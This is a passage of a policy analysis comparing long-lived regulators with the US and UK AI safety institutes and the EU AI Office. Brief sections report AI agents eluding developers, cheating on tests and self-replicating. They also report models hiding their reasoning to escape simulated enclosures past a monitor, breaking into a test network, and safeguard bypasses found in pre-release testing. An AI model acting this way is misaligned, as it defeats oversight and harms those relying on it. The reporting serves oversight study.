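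The government needed Parliament's permission to transfer statutory duties. It obtained the powers in 2011, having promised a public consultation before using them. Most respondents in 2012 opposed the transfer, and many feared that a general inspectorate would lose the specialist knowledge and public trust that the HFEA had built up. The Care Quality Commission was also in a weak position to take over, because it had recently faced severe criticism for missing the abuse of patients at a private hospital near Bristol. In January 2013 ministers decided to keep the HFEA and ordered a review of its efficiency.

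The statute slowed ministers down long enough for opponents to organise, though it did not make abolition impossible. Ministers could have abolished a unit created by ministerial decision without this delay. The outcome also depended on timing, since the consultation might have gone differently if the broader inspectorate had had a better reputation in 2012.

The HFEA has continued to regulate the same subject as the technology has changed. It went on to cover genetic tests on embryos, stem cell research and, after a 2015 change in the law, treatments that use a small amount of a donor's DNA to prevent inherited disease. It also deals with ordinary problems, such as clinics selling patients unproven extras. One of its clearest successes was reducing twin and triplet births, which are riskier for mothers and babies. The share of IVF births that were multiple fell from about a quarter in 2008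 to below a tenth by 2020.

The law balances expertise against independence. The chair and more than half of the other members must come from outside medicine and embryo research, but at least a third of the other members must come from those fields. Inspectors and scientific advisers provide more specialist knowledge.

The worst outcomes the HFEA guards against are grave ethical violations, such as cloning a baby, rather than mass deaths, so its record is weaker evidence about attention to catastrophes than the NRC's. Parliament itself banned cloned babies and set the 14-day limit, so HFEA officials enforce both rules but cannot quietly relax them to please clinics.

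### What the survivors share

The NRC and the HFEA have several protections that the RAC lacked.

| | NRC | HFEA | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Act of Parliament | Administrative decision |
| Main power | Licenses reactors | Licenses clinics and embryo research | Advised NIH, which could withhold grants |
| Main source of money | Fees from industry | Fees from clinics | NIH's budget |
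| Regular work | Inspections and licences | Inspections and licences | Proposals for research, later for gene therapy |
| Fate | Open since 1975 | Licensing since 1991 | Became a broader committee in 2019 |

Licensing probably matters most. Companies that dislike the NRC still cannot legally run a reactor without its license, so anyone who abolished it would have to give the work to someone else. When NIH ended the RAC's reviews, researchers simply had one fewer step to complete. A steady flow of cases also gives specialists practice. After American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, the NRC still had dozens of working plants to inspect.

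Fee income gives less independence than it seems to. Congress told the NRC in 1990 to recover at least 90% of its budget from those it regulates, but Congress still decides how much the agency may spend, which is why Domenici's threat was credible. Fees also tie the regulator's finances to the industry's plans. The NRC's staff grew by about a third between 2005 and 2010, to more than 4,000, as it prepared for a wave of new reactors. Most of the projects collapsed, and the agency had to shrink. Longstreth and colleagues now want lower fees because many reactor developers are small start-ups.

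Two surviving regulators are too few to prove that any of these features kept them open. The AEC also had a statute, licensing powers and plenty of cases, and Congress abolished it. These protections do more to keep a regulator open than to control what its leaders ask it to do, and they did not stop the NRC's mission from changing in 2025.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nuclear regulator can easily identify what it regulates, because a reactor stays in one place and its owner cannot hide it or quickly send a copy abroad. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works repeatedly mention that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development and that it changes very fast. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, because finding out why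 a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson.

A regulator's mandate is harder to keep narrow when the technology is general-purpose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not have to regulate what people do with electricity from a reactor. An AI regulator would receive complaints about fraud, jobs, schools and elections as well as biological weapons, and all of them could concern the same model. Legislators could limit the regulator to catastrophic risks, but it might then disagree with a model's developer about whether a particular danger qualified.

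Nuclear licensing is also a weaker precedent for AI because AI products change faster. The NRC's 18-month review of TerraPower's design was fast for a reactor that might run for decades, but an AI company may replace its best model several times in 18 months. An AI regulator could license companies and their safety procedures instead of each model, or require quick tests before release, but it would still have less time than the NRC to learn from one case before the next arrived.

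Some proposals Hatz reviews would make AI developers prove that their risks are below a set limit, as nuclear companies must. Nuclear engineers can draw on long experience to estimate how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable failure rates for a new model that might deceive its testers, and a capable system could cause several safeguards to fail together. An AI regulator could require the same kind of argument, but it should have much less confidence in any single number developers produce.

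The leading AI developers also have far more money than fertility clinics or reactor start-ups. They could easily pay a regulator's fees, hire away its best staff and fund long campaigns against rules they disliked. The NRC already struggles to recruit people whom private nuclear firms want. The HFEA collects fees from many clinics, but if an AI regulator got most of its income from a handful of companies, losing even one could cause a large budget shortfall.

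## The US AI institute since 2023

The US institute had no statute, no power over companies and was only 14 months old when President Trump took office in January 2025. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, had a statute, licensing powers and 50 years of practice when he changed its mission that year. The institute's host, NIST, ran many other AI programmes under the same president and Commerce Secretary. Comparing those programmes with the institute gives some idea of which of the institute's troubles came from its own work or design.

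### Founded by a department

The Biden administration announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after the president signed an executive order on AI safety. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST on its own authority and chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, to run it. In May 2024 the institute published a strategic vision with three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread safe practices, and to support other organisations working on safety.

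Much of the institute's early work dealt with catastrophic misuse. Its first draft guidance was about "dual-use" models, which can be used for harmful as well as peaceful purposes. Companies and trade associations commented on the draft, including the software industry group SIIA in a letter to Kelly, *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. Later that year the US and UK institutes jointly published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covering biology, cyberattacks and software development.

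Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, and Kelly left within weeks. The institute stayed open because the department, not the order, had created it. But it had lost its director and the presidential policy behind its work.

### A new mission in June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes a change of emphasis. The institute had concentrated on defining AI's risks and advising people how to reduce them. It would now pay more attention to the potential of commercial systems while still looking for safety problems.

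Lutnick gave the institute six duties, and NIST lists the same six under the institute's current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The table compares the two texts, except for the replacement of "AI" with "SI" throughout.

| Duty | June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security guidelines and voluntary standards | Works on standards with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and other parts of NIST | Works on standards with "NIST staff" |
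| Agreements with developers and tests for national security risks | Focuses on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Same |
| Capabilities of American and adversary systems | Also covers the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Same |
| Security flaws in adversaries' systems | Includes back doors and foreign influence | Same |
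| Coordination with other agencies | Names the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies | Same |
| Representing the United States abroad | Opposes burdensome foreign rules; seeks American dominance of standards with the Information Technology Laboratory | Seeks it with "NIST staff" |

The main change came in June 2025. Between 2025 and 2026, the only substantive change to the institute's duties was that two of them no longer named its partner, the Information Technology Laboratory. Only one of the six duties names weapons or cyberattacks, and none mentions loss of control. The word "demonstrable" also mattered, because in mid-2025 an official would have struggled to call a model's escape from human control a demonstrable risk. That became much easier in 2026, after AI agents had eluded their developers, even though the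 wording was the same.

Observers disagreed about what the first renaming meant. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, describes the same core mission under a new name, with support from both parties. Carvao (2025) calls it a pivot from reducing long-term risks to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The institute's duties partly support both readings, since it kept its tests for biological and chemical dangers while trade rivalry became an explicit part of its job.

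Later documents favour Carvao. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave the institute five areas of focus:

- spreading AI through the American economy
- shaping international conditions so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Tests for weapons risks could fit under secure deployment, but a presenter who considered them the institute's main job would probably have listed them separately.

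### More tasks on the same budget

In December 2025 the institute was seeking experts to help it carry out 17 tasks from the White House's AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. It planned to use ordinary federal hiring, guest researchers and partnerships with nonprofit organisations.

Its budget did not grow to match. The Associated Press story of 8 November 2026, carried by ABC News, puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, an article from Granted AI, a company that helps people apply for grants, gives the same figure for 2024 and 2025. It puts NIST's whole budget for 2026 at $1.85 billion, so the institute received about 0.5 per cent of its host's budget.

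If the institute divided $10 million equally among the 17 tasks and did nothing else, each task would get less than $600,000. Tirole expects core work to suffer in this situation, but nobody outside the institute can check whether it did, because the published figures do not break the budget down by subject.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the institute, but he lasted four days. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, with which it was in dispute. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) includes a milder account from a department official, who thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said that the department had decided while he was still completing the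 paperwork to go in a different direction.

The department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. The post was still empty sixteen weeks later, when the Associated Press published its story.

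Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has filled in as acting director. He had become director of NIST only three weeks before Fall resigned. The arrangement keeps the institute running, and its acting head can speak for all of NIST. But he also has to run NIST, whose work ranges from fire research to quantum physics, which creates the kind of bottleneck at the top that Jones and Baumgartner describe.

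The Burns episode also points to a staffing problem that an AI-only body may find hard to avoid. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for the few companies that build them. If a government quarrels with one of those companies, that company's former employees may become politically unacceptable.

### Who made the decisions in 2026

By May 2026 the administration was paying much more attention to dangerous models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. The immediate reason was a new class of models, including Anthropic's Mythos, that could find security flaws very quickly.

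The institute gained from this in some ways. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before and after release. The institute had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to follow Lutnick's directives.

But when a crisis came in June, other officials took the lead. The Commerce Department used its powers over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, then let them return around the end of the month. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick was central to the dispute and that his department's teams led the technical talks. The National Security Agency (NSA), the national cyber director, the White House science office and a Treasury official also took part. Some of the institute's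 staff may have been on the Commerce teams. 张's *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, concludes that the institute played no central role. It adds that officials left the institute off the list of agencies in "Gold Eagle", a July plan to coordinate information about software vulnerabilities, although the list included the Commerce Department.

In June the department got its way because it could forbid an export. The institute stayed in the background because it could only test what companies agreed to show it. Its narrow focus was not the reason, since a broad technology body without legal powers would have been in the same position.

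The institute has a part in the federal framework for testing frontier models before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a June executive order called for a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on the delay. In early November, the White House was still refusing to release information about the framework.

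The secrecy makes it impossible to tell what the institute does under the framework. It could be testing whether every important model helps with biological weapons or tries to escape control, in which case its attention to catastrophic risk would be greater than ever. Or it could be running a short list of cybersecurity tests while other agencies make the decisions.

### "Super intelligence" and the move towards the White House

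The institute's second renaming, in autumn 2026, was part of a government-wide change in terminology. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that he ordered the whole executive branch to adopt the term. Officials also use it for ordinary AI, so it does not mean a machine that outperforms humans at everything. The National Science Foundation, which funds research of all kinds, now has a page titled *Super Intelligence*, and NIST gave its own AI page the same title (*Super intelligence*, 2017).

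On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of large AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Open Magazine describes it as a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and contacts with industry and the public. Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar".

A week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story from the news site The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute. That would have been around April, when Burns and Fall were appointed, so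 the White House may have been involved in the institute well before October.

The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. The two reports probably describe the same arrangement, but neither shows whether the officials have physically moved or who now approves their findings.

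Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

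The case for closeness to the White House is stronger than it may look. In June, cabinet members and White House advisers settled the Anthropic dispute, and a test result is of little use to them if it arrives a week late. An interested president can also make departments cooperate, which a unit inside NIST cannot. Funding is less certain because it depends on Congress, where the new Democratic majority in the Senate may distrust the arrangement.

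The arrangement also ties the institute's work more closely to one president, and Lewis links that kind of dependence to shorter agency lives. An informal reporting line has no legal protection, so the next president could end it on the first day. If the White House uses the three senior people mainly for other work, that is a serious loss to a small organisation.

### What the institute published

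Publications are the best public evidence of what the institute worked on, although they leave out tests it kept secret. The table sorts its main publications by subject and by the name the institute used at the time.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute | CAISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, weapons and cyberattacks | Draft guidance on misuse; tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | | Draft on measuring uplift |
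| Loss of control | | Article on AI agents that cheat in tests | Guidance on incidents with rogue agents |
| Foreign models | | Assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both Chinese | |
| General test methods | | Documents on benchmarks, statistics and monitoring after release | |

Some of these, such as the assessments of Chinese models, could go in more than one row. An agent that cheats in a test may simply be exploiting a badly written test. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* would help both people who test for dangerous abilities and people who want to compare chatbots.

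Before it was renamed, the institute published results for American models and wrote about their misuse. The assessments it published in 2026, under its new name, were of Chinese models, and much of its other output since the change has been about how to test AI in general. NIST also lists an agreement to help the government evaluate AI before buying it. This work is useful, but most of it would be done even if nobody feared a catastrophe.

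The institute's work has changed less than the switch to Chinese models in its published evaluations suggests. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the institute could test them and publish the results without a company's permission. It needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American model, and the developer may insist on confidentiality. The new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI suggest that the institute was testing more American models in 2026 while publishing less about them.

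Even the reports on Chinese models seem to have stopped. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, and NIST's page for the institute shows no later assessment. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had ended. The timing fits several explanations, including Fall's resignation in July, the secret framework and the White House's desire to control the news. The Associated Press contrasts the lack of reports with the federal road-safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results.

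The institute still publishes some work. In October it issued guidance with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, on handling AI incidents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. The NSA contributed through its Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA, 2026), so the institute is no longer the government's only specialised AI unit.

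On 24 November, about two weeks after the Associated Press story, the institute released its draft on uplift, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft and the guidance on rogue agents are both more closely related to catastrophic risk than most of what the institute published earlier in the year. The guidance followed a series of real incidents, as theories of attention would predict. The uplift draft is more encouraging because it concerns a kind of harm that had not recently been in the news.

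### What happened to NIST's other AI work

NIST's other AI programmes moved in the same political direction with less trouble. NIST founded its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. NIST presented the AI centres as a way to establish American leadership in new technologies. In August 2026 they joined the Genesis Mission, a national effort that also led NIST to sign an agreement with the Energy Department to work together on biotechnology, quantum science and new materials. In a statement published by NIST, Raman called the work an example of NIST's commitment to American leadership in critical technologies.

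Other parts of NIST also test AI. In July, NIST launched a platform that grades models on data their developers have not seen, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). In August, it asked for comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a general method for evaluating AI in different fields.

Its cybersecurity staff kept publishing through the autumn. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on 2 November, presents the findings of their May workshop on AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended. The findings cover attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A week later the same programme released a draft on attacks against AI agents, open for comment until 18 December (NIST (2026)).

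Some of NIST's cybersecurity work overlaps with the institute's. If the administration closed the institute, NIST's cybersecurity staff could probably take over its guidance on incidents, but they would be much less able to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. NIST's breadth therefore gives some protection to the part of the institute's work that most resembles ordinary computer security.

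Several other NIST programmes deal only with AI, and none is known to have lost two directors in a few months. This also suggests that the danger did not come merely from working on AI. Those programmes help companies use AI or write technical documents that seldom embarrass anyone, whereas the institute has to judge products that the country's most valuable companies and the president's economic hopes depend on.

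### Narrowness, law and the host

The institute's narrow focus probably made it easier to single out. It had one subject, and its name included "safety", a word the new administration associated with its predecessor. A politician could signal a change of policy by renaming a single small office. If the same testers had worked as an unnamed team in the Information Technology Laboratory, Lutnick might have left them alone, or he might have overlooked them and given them no part in national policy. The visibility that made the institute a target in 2025 also helped it attract agreements with five leading developers.

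The lack of a statute explains more about how the changes happened. Lutnick rewrote the mission with a press statement, his department changed directors within a week, and Reuters mentions no vote or formal order behind the plan to move three officials. An act of Congress could have fixed the institute's duties, required it to publish its results and set a deadline for filling the top post. The House bill (House Science Committee, 2026) would do part of this by requiring the Commerce Secretary to establish the centre within NIST, under another new name. But Executive Order 14300 shows how far a president can redirect even an agency with a strong statute.

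NIST is harder to blame. The pressure came from the Commerce Secretary, who is the NIST director's superior, and from the White House. Nothing in the public record suggests that NIST moved the institute's staff to quantum computing or manufacturing, which is what critics of broad agencies usually worry about. NIST housed the institute and provided an acting director and colleagues with related skills, but it could not give the institute political independence because NIST had none itself.

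A standalone AI agency under a head whom the president could dismiss would have faced most of the same pressure. A list of duties in law would have protected it best. If Congress had written biological weapons and loss of control into an act in 2023, the administration could still have left the top job empty or kept the budget small, but Lutnick could not have dropped either subject with a press statement.

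## The UK institute and AI offices in other countries

Britain's institute opened in the same month as the American one. Both covered only AI, and neither had a statutory basis. The British institute has since outlasted two prime ministers and the ministry that housed it, and its work on catastrophic risks is much easier to find than the American institute's.

### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* notes that it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and then, in November 2023, the AI Safety Institute. Its name changed for a third time in 2025. Under Greasley and Hanretty's rule, which treats a new name as the end of a body, these changes count as three endings.

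The taskforce's three jobs were to research the risks of AI, find uses for it in public services, and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. Only the first went to the institute. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reports that the other two stayed with officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Congress separated safety from promotion in a similar way when it split the Atomic Energy Commission, but in Britain the institute and those officials still answered to the same minister.

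The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. This wording covers almost anything. Government Business' *UK launches AI Safety Institute* describes a remit ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most unlikely but extreme risks.

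### What the 2025 renaming changed

Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was handling through other programmes.

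He also gave it new work. A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. It would work closely with the defence ministry's scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. Chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks remained among its concerns, as did loss of control, although less prominently. Kyle cited the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report on the possibility of risks coming "from the models themselves".

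Ministers presented this as continuity. The UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), which records Kyle's statement, says the new name better reflects what the team had always focused on. Fortune (2025) quotes Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, saying much the same. But the launch announcement contradicts them by naming bias as part of the institute's work.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was deeply concerned that the UK institute had dropped its focus on bias, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute was more concerned about the partnership with the defence ministry, because it considers frontier models too vulnerable to cyberattack for military use.

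When it was renamed, the institute dropped one subject that could have competed with catastrophic risk for staff, but it added fraud and child abuse, which have identifiable victims and a powerful department asking for results. By Tirole's reasoning, the new crime team was a larger threat to the institute's core work than the dropped subject, unless the team had its own funding.

### The promised law

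Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Radmore, in *Government responds on governance of AI*, summarises a further commitment, to put the institute on a statutory footing. Ministers then became less definite. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, confirms that the government still had not introduced the promised law by October 2026.

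Instead of that law, the government has used other bills. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but by October they had not used the power. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers say they will look at strengthening a cybersecurity bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI that evades human oversight. British law would then cover loss of control, but as a problem for hospitals and utilities.

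Supporters of a statute disagree about what it should create. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes making the UK institute an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, and opposes making it a regulator. This would partly insulate it from ministers without changing its relationship with companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, focuses more on powers. It lists ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of any right to see models before release, any compulsory incident reports or any power to stop a dangerous release.

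### How it survived the end of its host

The institute faced its biggest organisational test in July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and abolished the three-year-old Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ball (2026) explains in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Rishi Sunak had created the department to give science and technology their own voice in the cabinet. Burnham's government argued that technology was part of every department's work and should not have a separate department.

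Most of the department's AI work was divided among other departments. The business department took over AI adoption in the economy and policy on emerging technologies, while the culture department received a team that builds AI tools for government. Koopman (2026) reports in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers admitted in September that some parts of the old department had not yet been assigned a new home. The institute moved as a unit, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) places it in the Cabinet Office, together with AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption.

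The broad technology department closed, but the narrow AI body inside it survived. A named unit with one job was easy to move, whereas officials who worked on AI risk as one part of a general technology team could have been split among three departments. This is a single case, and the department also ran science funding, telecoms and online safety, so Burnham's decision had little to do with AI risk. Still, it counts against the assumption that AI risk work is safer inside a large organisation with many duties.

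Burnham brought the institute closer to him, although the record of British executive agencies had suggested that a new minister might close a famous body founded by a predecessor. He gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table and set up an AI Taskforce under his office. In September the institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became the taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

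A drawback of the new location is that the Cabinet Office now has to spread AI through the civil service as well as test it for dangers. The taskforce itself exists largely to promote growth and better public services through AI. The institute has also been slow to answer to Parliament. In a September letter to its director, Henry de Zoete, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

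### Access by permission

The institute depends on developers' consent. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that, in 2024, a Commons committee found the institute had failed to get access to some unreleased models. Cooperation later improved. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the institute's tests had revealed many vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release.

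The arrangement works less well when a company does not want to wait. In a June 2026 debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords said the institute had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch. The peer said that some of these could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models.

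In September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access only after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not overrule an American export ban, and the leading developers could respond by releasing their models in Britain later.

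Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should rely less on early access. They suggest that it develop ways to verify companies' claims about their models. They also want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers by setting the standards that firms must meet to win government contracts. They admit that helping to build this industry would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. They understate this danger. The government estimates that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and ministers can count the jobs and exports it creates. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning implies that such a measurable task would draw staff away from catastrophic risks.

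### Whether the work drifted

If the institute had shifted its focus away from catastrophic risks after February 2025, its publications should show the change. The table groups some of the best-known ones.

| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Tests of five unnamed models (May 2024); tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Study of removing dangerous biology from training data (2025); *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) |
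| Cyberattacks | The same tests | Measurements of how long a cyber task models can complete (May 2026); simulated company networks (2026) |
| Loss of control | Tests of how well models act as agents; work on how developers could argue that a model is safe | Test of self-replication (April 2025); study of models that hide their abilities (2025); report on monitoring (December 2026) |
| Social effects | Grants for research on risks such as deepfakes | Large experiment on political persuasion by chatbots (2025) |
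| General tools | Inspect, free software for testing models | Further work on Inspect |

The institute published more about loss of control after it dropped "safety" from its name than before. Its test of self-replication, which checks whether a model could copy itself to other computers, came out more than a year before the agent incidents of summer 2026. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that the later *Frontier AI Trends Report* found success rates above 60% on such tasks, though copying outside the laboratory remained unlikely. So the institute was studying this danger before it made the news, whereas OTA seldom studied a danger that early. The institute also kept doing some work on social effects, and the experiment on persuasion was one of its largest.

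Two reports from December 2026 continue the pattern. In one, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning reveals when asked. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to notice that it is planning something its developer would forbid, and the institute says no other method can yet fully replace it.

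The other report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, describes tests on the institute's hardest simulated company network. Both OpenAI models broke into it unaided in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for the newer one. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in. However, it had also switched off the models' safeguards and provided no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Because these conditions favoured the models, the result doesn't show what a criminal could do with the public versions against an alert company.

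The institute may be devoting a growing share of its work to cyber risk. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is roughly a fivefold increase each year, so the emphasis may be a reasonable response to evidence. It also suits the cybersecurity agencies that the institute now works with. Publications cannot show whether the share is growing, because the most sensitive biological results stay secret and the crime team may work mainly through private advice to the Home Office.

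On this evidence the institute drifted from its launch remit by dropping bias and taking on crime, but it kept its focus on catastrophic risks. The American institute had the same narrow subject, voluntary access and lack of a statute, yet its published work moved towards trade rivalry and general test methods. Breadth and legal basis therefore cannot explain the difference. Money may explain it, since the British institute has about eight times the budget, but political support probably matters more. British ministers from both parties have wanted the institute's warnings and let it publish unflattering results about American models by name, which the US institute has largely stopped doing.

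*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) rates the institute's resilience as "strained", the third of four grades. It cites the missing statute, the early change of scope, and the lack of any replacement if the institute failed. The free release of Inspect is a partial safeguard, because testers elsewhere could keep using the software. The paper gives a grade of "failing" on whether outsiders can correct or halt a dangerous system.

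These ratings are one analyst's, and a statute would not guarantee a better rating. The paper also rates the US Food and Drug Administration "strained" for resilience, despite its strong legal powers, because it lost about 15% of its staff. Events since April fit the institute's rating fairly well. The institute survived the abolition of its host, which suggests more resilience than the paper found, but it lost access to new models for 17 days because of a request in Washington.

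### The EU AI Office

The European Union gave its AI Office the powers that Britain's institute lacks. The Office belongs to the European Commission's department for digital policy, which also deals with telecoms, online platforms and research funding. The Commission created it by its own decision in January 2024. The AI Act, which became law later that year, makes the Commission solely responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models and describes the Office as the part of the Commission that does this work. The Commission could therefore reorganise or rename the Office without a vote in the European Parliament, but it would still have to enforce the rules.

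The act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer has to test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The act set August 2026 as the start date for fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

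A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Howard Lutnick could rewrite the US institute's duties with a press statement, but a European commissioner who wanted to drop loss of control would have to revise the code, and the act would still require developers to deal with systemic risks.

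But catastrophic risk is a small part of what the Office does. When the Commission announced the Office's structure in May 2024, AI safety was one of five units. The others covered regulation and compliance, research on AI and robotics, innovation policy, and AI for social benefit. The Commission planned a staff of about 140, so an equal split would give the safety unit 28 people. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister says the British institute has over a hundred technical experts. The Office also promotes the industry it regulates, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

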